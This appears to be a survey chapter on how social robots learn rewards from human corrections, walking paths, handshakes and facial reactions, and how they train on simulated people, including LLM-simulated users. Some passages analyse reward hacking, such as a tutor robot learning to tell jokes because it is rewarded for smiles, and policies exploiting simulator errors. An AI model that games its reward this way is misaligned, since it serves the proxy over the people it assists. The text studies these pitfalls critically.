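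A robot can also learn from the timing of a correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Wang and Fitzgerald drew two kinds of comparison from each correction. For the first, they assumed that the person preferred the corrected movement to the one the robot had planned. For the second, they assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until the person stepped in, so they ranked each moment before the correction above the next.

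The corrected movements were especially useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while the moments before the correction were better for predicting when someone would step in. In tests used to choose the settings, predictions based on those earlier moments were off by 0.94 seconds on average, against 1.18 seconds for those based on the corrected movements. A model that combined both kinds of comparison did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people make. A tutor would need a different assumption about timing, because a teacher may let several poor hints pass out of politeness or while she is busy with another child.

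## Working out a reward from people's behaviour and reactions

Ratings and corrections take effort, but people also show what they want without meaning to teach anyone. For example, two colleagues who approach each other in a corridor both move to one side, though neither could say how much space they were trying to leave. One approach assumes that people act as if they had a hidden reward function, which a robot can estimate from what they do or how they react.

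A reward should also carry over to new situations better than copied actions do. A policy cloned in one corridor may have learned to steer left at a certain point, which is no use in a lobby with a pillar. A robot that has learned how walkers weigh personal space against travel time can work out a new path there. But it needs to have found the right reward, and several rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

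### From paths to weights

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If the only requirement is that the recorded behaviour be optimal, a reward of zero everywhere meets it, because all behaviour is then equally good. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which avoids this problem and has become a common starting point in social navigation.

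The designer first chooses features of a path x, such as how long it takes and how close it comes to other people. As in learning from pushes, the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

The method then assumes that people are more likely to take paths with a higher reward:

P(x) = exp R(x) / Σ exp R(x′)

The sum runs over every path x′ the person could have taken. A path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. If there are only two possible paths, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for preference comparisons, with the person's choice in place of a rater's answer.

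Training repeatedly compares the recordings with what the formula predicts and adjusts each weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α[average of fᵢ in the recordings − average of fᵢ that the formula predicts]

If real walkers leave more space than the formula predicts, training raises the weight on space. Training stops when the predicted averages match the observed ones. Many probability distributions would match those averages, and the exponential formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. It therefore adds no assumptions about people beyond the averages.

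### Two explanations for 1.2 metres

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot watches people pass each other in a corridor and finds that they leave 1.2 metres between them on average. The reward's only feature is the passing distance. If the corridor is wide enough for people to pass at 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 or 1.8 metres, someone who doesn't care about distance and picks at random will also average 1.2 metres, so the fitted weight on distance is zero.

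Now suppose the corridor has no room for 1.8 metres. Picking at random among the other three distances gives an average of 1.0 metres, so the weight has to rise. At a weight of 1 the predicted average is 1.10 metres, and at about 2.1 it reaches 1.2. At that weight the walkers like distance enough to take the widest of the three options 62% of the time.

The same 1.2 metres can therefore come from people's preference for keeping their distance or from a wide corridor, and the robot can't tell which unless it knows what else the walkers could have done. A robot that has wrongly learned a weight of zero will pass people at 0.6 metres a third of the time in the narrower corridor, compared with 12% for a robot that has learned the preference for distance. Recordings from several corridors would help, because the two explanations imply different averages when the width changes.

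The designer has to choose the features and the possible paths before maximum entropy can determine which distribution to use. If the designer leaves out a feature, recording people in more places won't supply it. For example, someone who keeps away from a wall may end up close to a passer-by, and a model with no feature for walls will treat this as a reward for being near people.

### Learning from people means predicting them

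The formula also needs the predicted average of each feature, which in a corridor depends on other people. If a walker moves left, the person coming the other way moves too, and the distance between them depends on both. To fit the weights, the software must therefore already be able to predict how people respond to each other, so the inverse method, which was meant to supply the missing reward, needs the missing simulator as well.

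*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 journal paper by Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, deals with this by assigning a single probability to the paths of all the people in an encounter. One set of weights describes how they make room for each other. The features are travel time, acceleration, speed, closeness to others and closeness to obstacles.

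The software has to handle the choice between left and right separately, because any path halfway between them leads to a collision. It first assigns a probability to each combination of sides on which people might pass, and can learn local customs such as passing on the right, or how strongly people avoid walking through a group. It then generates many sample encounters for each combination and averages their features.

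The researchers used two sets of recordings. In the first, four people spent an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 metres, reading and memorising newspaper articles at numbered spots. At a signal they all walked to the next spot and had to get out of each other's way. This gave 81 encounters. The second set had 71 encounters from 12 minutes of video of a hotel entrance. On both sets, the learned model predicted unseen encounters better than three other pedestrian models.

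Ten people then watched animations and judged whether each showed real walkers or simulated ones. They judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68% of the animations from the learned model and 35% of those from an older model in which simulated forces push pedestrians apart. With 100 judgements of each kind, the gap between 79% and 68% has a standard error of about six points, so it is unclear whether viewers noticed a difference. The learned model was clearly more convincing than the older one. But the animations showed only moving dots, and the test did not measure how people feel when a robot approaches them.

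The software steers a robot by treating it as one more pedestrian. It finds the most likely combination of paths for the robot and the people around it, sends the robot along its own path and recalculates five times a second. An ordinary planner that treats people as moving obstacles can get stuck when two people fill a corridor, because it finds no free path. In ten simulated encounters, such a planner had to stop for 60% of the time when it tried to keep 0.8 metres away from people. The robot using the learned model never stopped, and its closest approach averaged 0.34 metres, close to the planner's 0.38.

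The comparison favours the learned model in one respect. The simulated pedestrians replayed recordings in which they had made room for a third person, so they made room for the robot whatever it did. Kretzschmar and colleagues' method assumes such cooperation, and they say it would not suit an evacuation, where people look after themselves. They also ran demonstrations of a robotic wheelchair with real people in a corridor, but gave no count of successes and failures. When one pedestrian insisted on the side the wheelchair had planned to use, the wheelchair changed its plan and gave way.

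Later researchers have tried to make the method more efficient and to improve how it models other people. *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) learns from public recordings of pedestrians and reuses stored experience to reduce the practice needed. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) argues that the maximum-entropy method is inherently designed for a single agent. The paper uses several reward functions and a solver from game theory to work out how people with those rewards would move together. The amount of computation is still a problem, because the software has to find the best behaviour again each time the reward changes. *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation* (2026) cites this as a weakness and learns whole paths directly instead.

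### Waiting at a doorway

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hand-picked features with a neural network. The network takes an overhead view of a doorway, the recent paths of a robot and a person, and the robot's goal, and produces a map that gives every 10-centimetre square a reward. Training follows the same rule as before, except that it compares the squares the demonstrator visited with those the robot would be expected to visit.

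The researchers had only 15 demonstrations, so they added artificial ones that began a little to either side of the originals. They also penalised sharp differences in reward between neighbouring squares, because the robot could get stuck on an isolated high value. The robot learned from the demonstrations to wait at the side until the person had come through, although nobody had told it to give way.

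They tested the system in 13 new episodes at the same simulated doorway, with five runs of each. A standard collision-avoidance program got stuck in 10 of the 13. A version with a written rule, which returned to its starting point after ten seconds of deadlock, succeeded in about 82% of runs, and the learned reward succeeded in about 92%. The difference is only six or seven runs out of 65, which could easily be luck. The time saved is more convincing. When the person and the robot had to negotiate, the person typically took 20 seconds longer with the written rule than with the learned reward, and the robot took 30 seconds longer.

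This robot didn't have to predict how people respond to it, because the simulated person always had priority and never backed off. Real people hesitate at doorways and wave each other through. All the tests used one doorway. Neither this study nor Kretzschmar and colleagues' compared its learned reward with a cloned policy. Both show that a robot can recover a useful reward from a small amount of data, but they don't test whether that reward carries over to new settings better than copied actions do, which is plausible.

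### A handshake as the reward

Engineers can also build a reward from people's reactions to the robot, instead of inferring one from recorded paths. An early example is the greeting robot that Akalin and Loutfi reviewed, which had four actions and earned a reward for a completed handshake. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues put a Pepper humanoid in a cafeteria, a reception area and common rooms for about four hours a day. A touch sensor under a woollen glove detected whether anyone took the robot's hand. This counts as implicit feedback because a person who shakes the robot's hand is returning a greeting, not trying to teach it. The robot trained only after each day's session, because pausing to compute in front of someone would have been rude.

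Many of the robot's actions were random. The researchers planned to reduce the share of random actions from 100% to 10% over 28,000 steps, but the robot took only 13,938 steps in the 14 days. By that schedule, 55% of its actions were still random at the end, and the average over the whole period was 78%. It would have offered its hand at random about 2,700 times. The experiment was possible only because an unwanted handshake is a small nuisance.

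In the final test, three volunteers saw new scenes with the robot's choice of action and decided by majority vote whether it was right. They approved 95.3% of the choices. In the published examples, the robot waits when someone is working on a laptop or has their hands full, and waves at a person coming down the stairs. The robot was rewarded only for handshakes, so it had learned to wave because waving sometimes leads to one. However, the volunteers saw the robot's choice before judging each scene, and several actions can be acceptable in the same scene, so 95.3% is probably generous.

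Qureshi and colleagues also varied the penalty for a refused handshake. With no penalty the robot offered its hand all the time, and with a penalty of 1 it rarely did. A short calculation shows why. If p is the chance that the person accepts and c is the penalty, the average reward for an offer is p − (1 − p)c. Leaving later rewards aside, an offer is worth making when p is above c/(1 + c), which is 9% for a penalty of 0.1 and 50% for a penalty of 1. The volunteers' judgements agreed best with a penalty of 0.1. The robot learned from people's reactions when a handshake was likely, but the designers still decided how readily it should offer one.

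The sensor also registers a touch without confirming that it came from a person's hand. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), a follow-up with the same kind of robot, describes the robot grabbing "an object (hopefully the person's hand)" after detecting a touch. The same group had already added a mechanism for directing attention in *Show, Attend and Interact* (2017), in which the robot again spent 14 days among people. According to Akalin and Loutfi, another of the group's robots tracked eye contact and smiles as well as handshakes. Eye contact and smiles provide more information about an encounter than a touch does, but they are harder to interpret.

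### Reading approval from faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, asked how much a robot can learn from the face of someone who isn't trying to teach it. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they wanted it to do well. They knew a camera was recording their reactions for research, but nobody asked them to guide the taxi.

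The six researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched an observer's face alongside a disguised version of the game and guessed which of the three objects was best and which was worst. On average they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scored 78%, and one did worse than chance. Faces therefore carry some information about the reward, but even people find it hard to extract.

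A neural network then learned to predict the reward from facial movements, nods and head shakes, including reactions that came after the event. On new recordings of the same observers, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. The researchers also tested it live with ten new people. The taxi started with no information about the objects' values and updated its estimates using each person's face. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi that drove at random, which is a weak baseline. In seven, its final ranking led to the best behaviour.

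The network receives no information about the task, so that it can also work on other tasks. Cui and colleagues used it to rank eight recordings of a robot arm sorting rubbish, from the facial reactions of 14 of the original observers. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a notable result for a network trained on a taxi game, but it relied on averaging over many people's reactions, and a robot usually has only one tutor.

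Leaving the situation out of the network's input lets it transfer, but also makes ambiguous faces harder to read. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People usually use the situation to tell which. Cui and colleagues suggest training on particular users and adding other signals, such as gaze. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the observers sat in a quiet room with nothing to do but watch the taxi. A child who frowns at 37 is probably reacting to the number, and a robot that has just offered a hint would have to work out that the frown wasn't a reaction to the robot.

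### A general reward for social robots

*A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) proposes a single reward that any social robot could use. Kingsford argues that evolution has equipped infants to respond to faces, voices and company, so they don't learn social behaviour from nothing. A robot rewarded through similar basic cues could learn the rest from experience, and designers wouldn't have to write rules for each culture. He also accepts that nobody can simulate the people a robot meets, so he wants robots to learn during long periods of real use.

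His Social Reward Function uses existing software to estimate which emotions a face and a voice express. In simplified form, the reward at each moment is

r = k_face (w_face · x_face) + k_voice (w_voice · x_voice)

where each x lists the estimated strength of every emotion, each w says how good or bad that emotion is, and the two values of k set how much the face and the voice count. A further term rewards people's presence. The facial software identified the right emotion in 69% of test images, and the voice software managed about a third of recordings at best when it heard new speakers. The designer still sets the weights, so the formula contains a view of which feelings a robot ought to cause.

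Kingsford tested the function on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube, including interviews, debates, Senate hearings and people crying. Each clip had a label from −2 to +2 for how much a robot should be rewarded if it had caused the scene. The function's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with these labels, so they account for about a quarter of the variation. It often mistook lively but neutral speech for anger or fear. The clips came from only 75 videos and showed people with each other, not with robots. Pandemic restrictions prevented the planned experiments with a real robot.

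A correlation of 0.49 might be good enough to compare two robots over hundreds of encounters. It is much weaker support for training a robot, because training changes which situations occur. Training pushes a robot toward whatever scores highest, including anything the software misclassifies as happiness, whereas the YouTube clips were not chosen to get a high score.

### When the robot can cause the smile

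Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tutor's hint makes a child smile 30% of the time and helps her 40% of the time, while a joke makes her smile 80% of the time and never helps. A robot with smiles as its reward will learn to tell jokes, even if it reads every face correctly. Kingsford warns that a robot might keep surprising people or provoke nervous laughter. He suggests using several kinds of signal, better data, and programs trained to search for scenes that the function scores highly but people dislike. These measures would catch nervous laughter but not the jokes, because the child enjoys them.

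Good interactions can also feel unpleasant at the time. Kingsford gives the example of hard exercise, which looks unpleasant but may be worth it. He replies that a robot that adds up rewards over a long enough period will accept some discomfort now for better moods later. This works only if the robot can observe those later moods. Winkle and colleagues' coach saw its runners only during the run, so it could not observe their moods the next morning.

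A more promising approach is to treat reactions as evidence about the reward, rather than as the reward itself. Cui and colleagues' taxi did this in the live sessions. It inferred from the observer's face that passengers were valuable and then went to find passengers, so making the observer laugh would not have increased its reward. It could still be misled if its behaviour changed people's faces in ways the network hadn't learned. It also needed a short list of possible rewards to choose from, in this case the six ways to rank three objects. Nobody has such a list for tutoring, although an expert could draw up a few candidates.

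Cui and colleagues point out that someone who knows a robot adapts to facial expressions could fake them to control it, which could cause trouble around other people, such as in a busy hospital corridor. They also warn that the same technique could be used to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent and make the messages more persuasive. A network trained on a few faces may also misread groups of people who were missing from its data.

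### The European rule on inferring emotions

The European Union's AI Act limits where robots may learn in this way. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as faces and voices. Detecting a smile doesn't count unless the system uses the smile to infer an emotion.

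The European Commission interprets the ban broadly in its guidelines of February 2025. Its examples of prohibited uses include a school using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. It interprets the medical exception narrowly, as covering therapy but not general monitoring of wellbeing. A robot tutor that used Kingsford's function in a European school would almost certainly break the law, because the function works by naming emotions. Cui and colleagues' network predicts a reward without naming an emotion, so a developer might argue that the ban doesn't cover it. Building a product on that argument would be risky, because the Commission's school example involves inferring interest and attention.

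The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The ban also doesn't cover the handshake robot, whose glove infers no emotion, or a robot that learns from the paths people take through a doorway. A robot in a shopping mall could still respond to visitors' faces, because the ban protects staff and students but not customers. However, the Act treats emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk and requires operators to tell people about it. In a classroom, the tutor could use what the child does on the touchscreen, including her answers and the length of her pauses, which is also the evidence least likely to result in a robot being rewarded for telling jokes.

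## Building simulated people anyway

A robot with a good reward function still needs someone to practise on. People in a cafeteria tolerated a robot that offered its hand at random about 2,700 times, but no school would let a robot tutor try thousands of random hints on its pupils. The tutor can practise on a simulated child instead, because it can't upset her and a programmer can reset the simulation after every mistake.

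Simulation is also much faster than real practice. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 100 million simulated steps, each lasting a tenth of a second, to train a robot to move among pedestrians. The same practice on real pavements would take about 116 days of non-stop driving, and the robot would hit many people while learning. The simulation took 26 hours on a single graphics card.

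A faithful simulator would need an accurate model of human behaviour, which nobody has. People who build simulators argue that a rough model is enough for some tasks. For example, a robot crossing a lobby has to predict where people will be in the next few seconds, but it doesn't need to know why they are in a hurry.

### Why people are hard to simulate

A simulator has to produce a reaction to anything the robot might do, including actions that no robot has yet tried on a person. Much of what determines a person's reaction is also hidden, so a simulated child who stops at 37 needs an internal state that specifies whether she is calculating or lost.

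A simulator also has to get timing right. People may take a half-second pause before an answer as thought and a three-second pause as a fault, so a simulator that gets only the order of events right will teach a robot to speak at the wrong moments. In a group, the possible reactions multiply. If five people can each respond to a robot in three ways, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the designer can't treat the five as independent because people influence one another's reactions.

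People also behave differently as they get used to a robot. Children who crowd around it on Monday may ignore it by Friday, and office workers who learn that it always stops for them may start to cut in front of it. A simulation that was accurate at first will then be wrong. How people adapt depends on how the robot behaves, and training is still changing that. The designer therefore has to predict how people will adapt to a policy that doesn't exist yet.

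### The freezing robot

A common shortcut is to predict where people would walk if the robot weren't there and then plan a path around them. In a crowd, the robot often finds no path that is safe under these predictions, so it stops. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. In Kretzschmar and colleagues' simulated encounters, the ordinary planner had this problem and spent 60% of its time standing still.

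*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes part of the problem to growing uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's prediction of a walker's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres after one second and 0.9 metres after three. A planner that stays two standard deviations away on either side would block off a strip 3.6 metres wide at three seconds, so in a corridor 2.4 metres wide, a single walker three seconds away would stop the robot.

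Better predictions would shrink the strip, but they would not solve the problem. Suppose two people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side down the same corridor with equal gaps of 47 centimetres between them and to the walls. The robot needs 90 centimetres, so it would have no way through even if it predicted perfectly where they would walk without it. Yet the three gaps add up to 1.4 metres. If both people move towards the same wall, one by about 27 centimetres and the other by about 53, the robot has a metre and they still have 20 centimetres between them.

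People make room like this all the time, but the planner rules it out by predicting them as if they were alone. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause drew attention to this in 2010. *Frozone* (2020) explains that the early work on freezing argued that even perfect predictions don't help unless the planner also models how people and the robot cooperate. *Frozone* also points out that researchers tested the resulting methods with fixed overhead cameras or in simulation, where a robot doesn't lose sight of people as it moves.

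Freezing still affects recent planners. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* tested one that estimates the probability of a collision from each person's likely position and the uncertainty about it. The planner ran out of time in 18.5% of episodes in cramped simulated scenes. The researchers observed that it failed when uncertainty grew so high that every path it considered would probably lead to a collision. It ran out of time in only 3.3% of episodes in a more open scene. In both settings, it also spent more of its time at least half a metre from people than any other method did, so it would have ranked first if the methods had been scored on personal space.

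A training simulator has to avoid the same mistake. The robot may learn to wait for gaps that don't come if the simulated walkers never make way, or to push through if they always do.

### How a robot learns the simulator's mistakes

Suppose that cutting in front of someone saves a robot time worth 0.1 and that a collision costs it 1.5. If the person fails to give way with probability q, the average gain from cutting in is

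0.1(1 − q) − 1.5q

which is positive as long as q is below 6.25%. If simulated walkers fail to give way 2% of the time, the robot gains 0.068 on average and learns to cut in. If real people fail to give way 10% of the time, the same behaviour loses 0.06. The simulator is wrong by only eight percentage points, but training turns this into a policy of cutting in front of everyone.

Training in a simulator also steers the robot towards actions whose benefits the simulator overestimates. For example, a robot tutor might have 20 possible hints that each help real children half the time, and a simulator whose estimate for each hint is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The robot picks the hint with the highest estimate, which on average appears to help 69% of the time. With 655 options, as Senft and colleagues' school robot had, the chosen hint would appear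 to help about 81% of the time, though the real figure would still be 50%. More practice in the simulator only makes the robot more reliable at finding the hint with the highest simulated success rate.

Small errors in the simulated person also add up over an encounter, as they do for a cloned policy that never recovers from its mistakes. Suppose a simulated person has at most a 1% chance of responding differently from a real one in any situation, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Over a 10-step encounter, the simulated and real totals can differ by up to about half a point out of 10. Over a tutoring session of 120 decisions, they can differ by up to about 51 points out of 120.

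Real encounters usually do better than this worst case, especially in a crowd, where each passer-by soon leaves. But a child who loses patience three minutes into a session is still there at minute twenty. Simulation should therefore suit short encounters much better than long ones.

### Walkers that follow rules

The oldest simulated pedestrians follow a few written rules. In the *social force model*, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, walkers speed up towards their goals while other people and obstacles push them away. A common version gives each walker the acceleration

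(v₀ − v)/τ + Σ A e^(−d/B) n

where v₀ is the velocity the walker wants, v is the current velocity and τ is roughly the time it takes to adjust. The sum runs over nearby people and obstacles. For each, d is the distance, n is the direction away from it, A is the strength of the push and B determines how fast the push fades. If B is 0.3 metres, an extra 30 centimetres of distance cuts the push by 63%.

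Another popular method, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), has each walker work out the smallest change in velocity that would prevent a collision and make half of that change, assuming the other walker will make the other half. If the other walker is looking at a phone and doesn't react, the first correction is only half as large as it should be. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* points out that the social force model can't represent complex interactions in crowds, and that ORCA has difficulty when people keep a nearly constant speed.

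Rule-based walkers react to the robot, so a policy can exploit them. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation* deals with this by making the robot invisible to the walkers during training. They avoid each other but not the robot, so the robot has to do all the avoiding. In testing, the walkers can see the robot and give way to it, which is more realistic.

The robot trained among five people and three obstacles. In tests with up to ten people, its three versions reached the goal in 94% to 95% of episodes and hit a person in at most 0.3%. The tests covered nine kinds of scene, such as doorways and crossing traffic, three of them new to the robot. The collision rate may be low partly because the walkers in these tests could step aside, and the study has no test with walkers who ignored the robot. Hiding the robot from walkers during training stops it from learning to rely on politeness, but also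 from learning anything useful about how people respond, such as that slowing down early invites someone to go first.

The researchers then used simulation to adjust the policy to the sensors of two wheeled robots and ran it on both. They call the deployment successful but don't report how many trials they ran or how many failed.

Rules can describe groups as well. People in conversation usually stand facing a shared space, an arrangement called an F-formation. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) put two simulated people in such a formation and trained a robot to join them. One force pushed members apart when they stood too close, another kept them at similar distances from the centre, and a third drew in anyone left outside. The robot earned a reward for moving with these forces and lost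 some of it if its approach made the other two move. Two weights, "egoism" and "altruism", set how much the robot's own progress and the disturbance to others counted, respectively.

The researchers compared the learned approach with that of a robot moved directly by the forces. Twenty students watched videos of both from above, and 12 people then stood talking with an experimenter while a real Pepper humanoid came up to them. Both groups found the learned approach more polite, more sociable and less rude, but neither found it significantly more human-like. The group of 12, mostly computer science students, is a small sample, but the result is direct evidence that a robot can learn behavior people appreciate from very crude simulated people, at least for an approach that lasts seconds.

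### Replaying real pedestrians

Designers can avoid writing rules by recording real people and having the simulated ones repeat their movements. This preserves real speeds, hesitations and crossings. But the simulated people can't react to the robot, and will walk straight through it if it gets in the way.

Wang and colleagues built a simulator of this kind from first-person walking tours on the internet. They collected 44 videos from 29 cities and cut the 25 used for training into 6,075 usable 20-second clips. Software extracted a map of where a robot could drive and each pedestrian's position and velocity. The simulated robot starts near the position of the person who held the camera, but can then move freely. The map shifts with it while the pedestrians follow their recorded paths. The reward is +5 for reaching the goal and −5 for any collision, with smaller terms for progress and smooth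 movement.

To find out whether pedestrians' reactions matter, the researchers trained the same kind of policy with three kinds of pedestrian. The first kind replayed the recorded paths. The second, social-force pedestrians, followed those paths but moved aside for the robot. The third kind came from Trajectron++, a neural network they trained on the same videos to predict people's next movements from the recent movements of everyone nearby, including the robot. They then tested every policy with every kind of pedestrian, and also in Arena, a separate simulator with social-force pedestrians. The table gives success rates.

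| Pedestrians in training | Tested with replayed pedestrians | Tested with social-force pedestrians | Tested with learned pedestrians | Arena | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 91.4% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% | 19 of 20 |
| Social-force | 75.6% | 88.7% | 75.5% | 58.1% | not tested |
| Learned | 90.0% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 70.0% | 15 of 20 |

The policy trained with replayed pedestrians, who never reacted, did best in every test, though its lead over the policy trained with learned pedestrians was tiny in the first three. More surprisingly, the policy trained with social-force pedestrians did worst even among social-force pedestrians. It hit them in 7.6% of episodes, compared with 1.8% for the policy trained on replays, and spent more than three times as long within 1.2 metres of them. Learning to rely on pedestrians stepping aside can't fully explain this result, because the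 pedestrians in that test stepped aside too. Training with pedestrians who step aside may produce too few collisions for a new policy to learn from.

Wang and colleagues argue that the variety in real recordings helps more than an approximate model of how people react. They suggest that the learned model smooths out rare behaviour and accumulates errors as it runs. With a quarter of the training videos, the success rate was 81.8% and collisions with pedestrians were three times as frequent as with the full set.

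The physical test used a four-legged robot in one indoor and one outdoor scene. People acted out five scripted encounters in each scene, and each policy was run twice on every encounter. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting an obstacle or coming within 30 centimetres of anyone. The policy trained on replays succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. A conventional controller that did not account for how fast people were moving succeeded in eight. It often failed because it kept going until someone was already close.

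This is good evidence that a policy trained only on replayed people can work on a real robot. The advantage over learned pedestrians is less certain, because with 20 trials each, a gap as large as 19 to 15 would arise by chance almost one time in five between equally good policies. In Arena, where each policy faced 160 scenarios, the gap is larger than the likely sampling error. The researchers tested only one selected policy of each kind, though, and another training run might have turned out differently. The scripted encounters also gave people little freedom to react, which favours a policy trained with replayed people, who can't react at all.

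The simulator is inaccurate in other ways too. When the researchers replayed the camera holder's own path as the robot's path, the software counted a collision with a pedestrian in 21% of clips. So many camera holders probably didn't bump into someone while filming, so most of these collisions must come from errors in the estimated positions or from the size of the simulated robot. The robot still learned well, so a simulator for teaching collision avoidance apparently doesn't have to be accurate as long as it presents enough varied and difficult situations.

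The same videos allow a fair comparison between practice and copying. A policy that imitated the camera holder reached the goal in 55.3% of episodes, compared with 91.4% for one that practised in the simulator. Practice gave the robot many chances to recover from its own mistakes, which the recordings alone could not provide.

Training with simulated people did not make the reward easier to write. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of people, the policy spent more time within that distance, and collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. The researchers don't explain why. The result shows that a reasonable penalty can make a policy's behaviour much worse, though in a simulator the collisions hurt nobody.

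### Walkers with bodies

A replayed pedestrian in Wang and colleagues' simulator is a moving disc. This is enough for a robot that receives only positions and velocities, but not for one that has to infer from someone's posture which way they are about to turn. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates pedestrians with complete bodies in realistic indoor scenes. A diffusion model plans each person's path over the next five seconds, accounting for other people and the floor plan. A second network, trained with a reward for movements that resemble motion-capture recordings, then moves 24 joints to follow that path.

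The researchers compared these pedestrians with ones that had the same bodies but followed social-force paths. The learned pedestrians completed 88.7% of their walks without falling or bumping into anything, compared with 74.2% for the social-force pedestrians. They bumped into one another in 7.8% of walks, compared with 17.2%. Their postures were also more varied, and closer to motion-capture data, than those of the ready-made animated people in a commercial simulator. These results show improvements in how simulated people walk, but none of the measures tests whether they react to a robot as real people would.

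Xia and colleagues say that policies trained on their platform transfer to real robots without further tuning. To show this, they tested a wheeled robot, trained entirely in simulation, in a school corridor and a crowded lobby. In the corridor, the robot moved slightly left to make room for someone coming the other way. In the lobby, it found its way out of a space narrowed by two people and an obstacle.

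The two runs show that direct transfer can work, but the paper gives no success rate for real trials, so we don't know how often it does. The researchers also didn't test the same routes with a robot trained on simpler pedestrians. Wang and colleagues' robot succeeded after training with discs that couldn't react, so the realistic bodies may not have made the difference.

### Simulated people who talk

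Rules and recordings of movement are little help to a robot that holds conversations. Large language models can simulate a customer, patient or pupil, and developers of text-based assistants already use them to test and train their systems. Robots could practise with the same simulated partners, so it matters how closely those partners resemble real people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 human participants. Both groups used the same customer-service assistant on 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The study tested text agents, not robots, so the interactions involved no speech, facial expressions or body movement. The human participants were also playing roles, so they may have been more patient than customers with a real refund at stake.

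Zhou and colleagues scored each aspect of behaviour by comparing how often it occurred among simulated users (M) and human ones (H):

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other measures: how closely simulated users' ratings match people's, and whether the assistant succeeds equally often with simulated users and with people. The best simulator scored 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7.

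The simulated users were too helpful. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and simulators tended to give the assistant all the details it needed at once. When something went wrong, they often politely tried another approach where a person might complain. The assistant succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people but on up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions.

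Simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did about how the conversation went. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, overrated the assistant's human-likeness by 55% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. A robot that learned from such ratings would get too little warning when it annoyed someone. An automatic check on the outcome could not replace human feedback either, because people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful.

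Asking a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably help. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another comparison on text-based tasks, found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's, and found that instructions could partly correct such differences. But when Zhou and colleagues told a simulator about the differences they had found, some of its habits improved while its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models were not always more realistic either.

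Simulated people's excess politeness might not matter for training if it were constant. A robot choosing between two remarks needs to know which one people take better, and raising both ratings by the same amount doesn't change the order. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested whether simulators get such differences right. The study took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with one written by a simulator.

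Real users objected to 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, a difference of 12.3 percentage points. The main simulator, based on a recent GPT model, objected to 27.1% of each. It mostly objected when the chatbot was factually wrong, even when the chatbot agreed with the simulated user. A robot that practised with it would not learn that people object more when someone contradicts them. Giving the simulator examples of real replies brought its overall objection rate closer to that of real users but did not reproduce the difference between challenges and endorsements.

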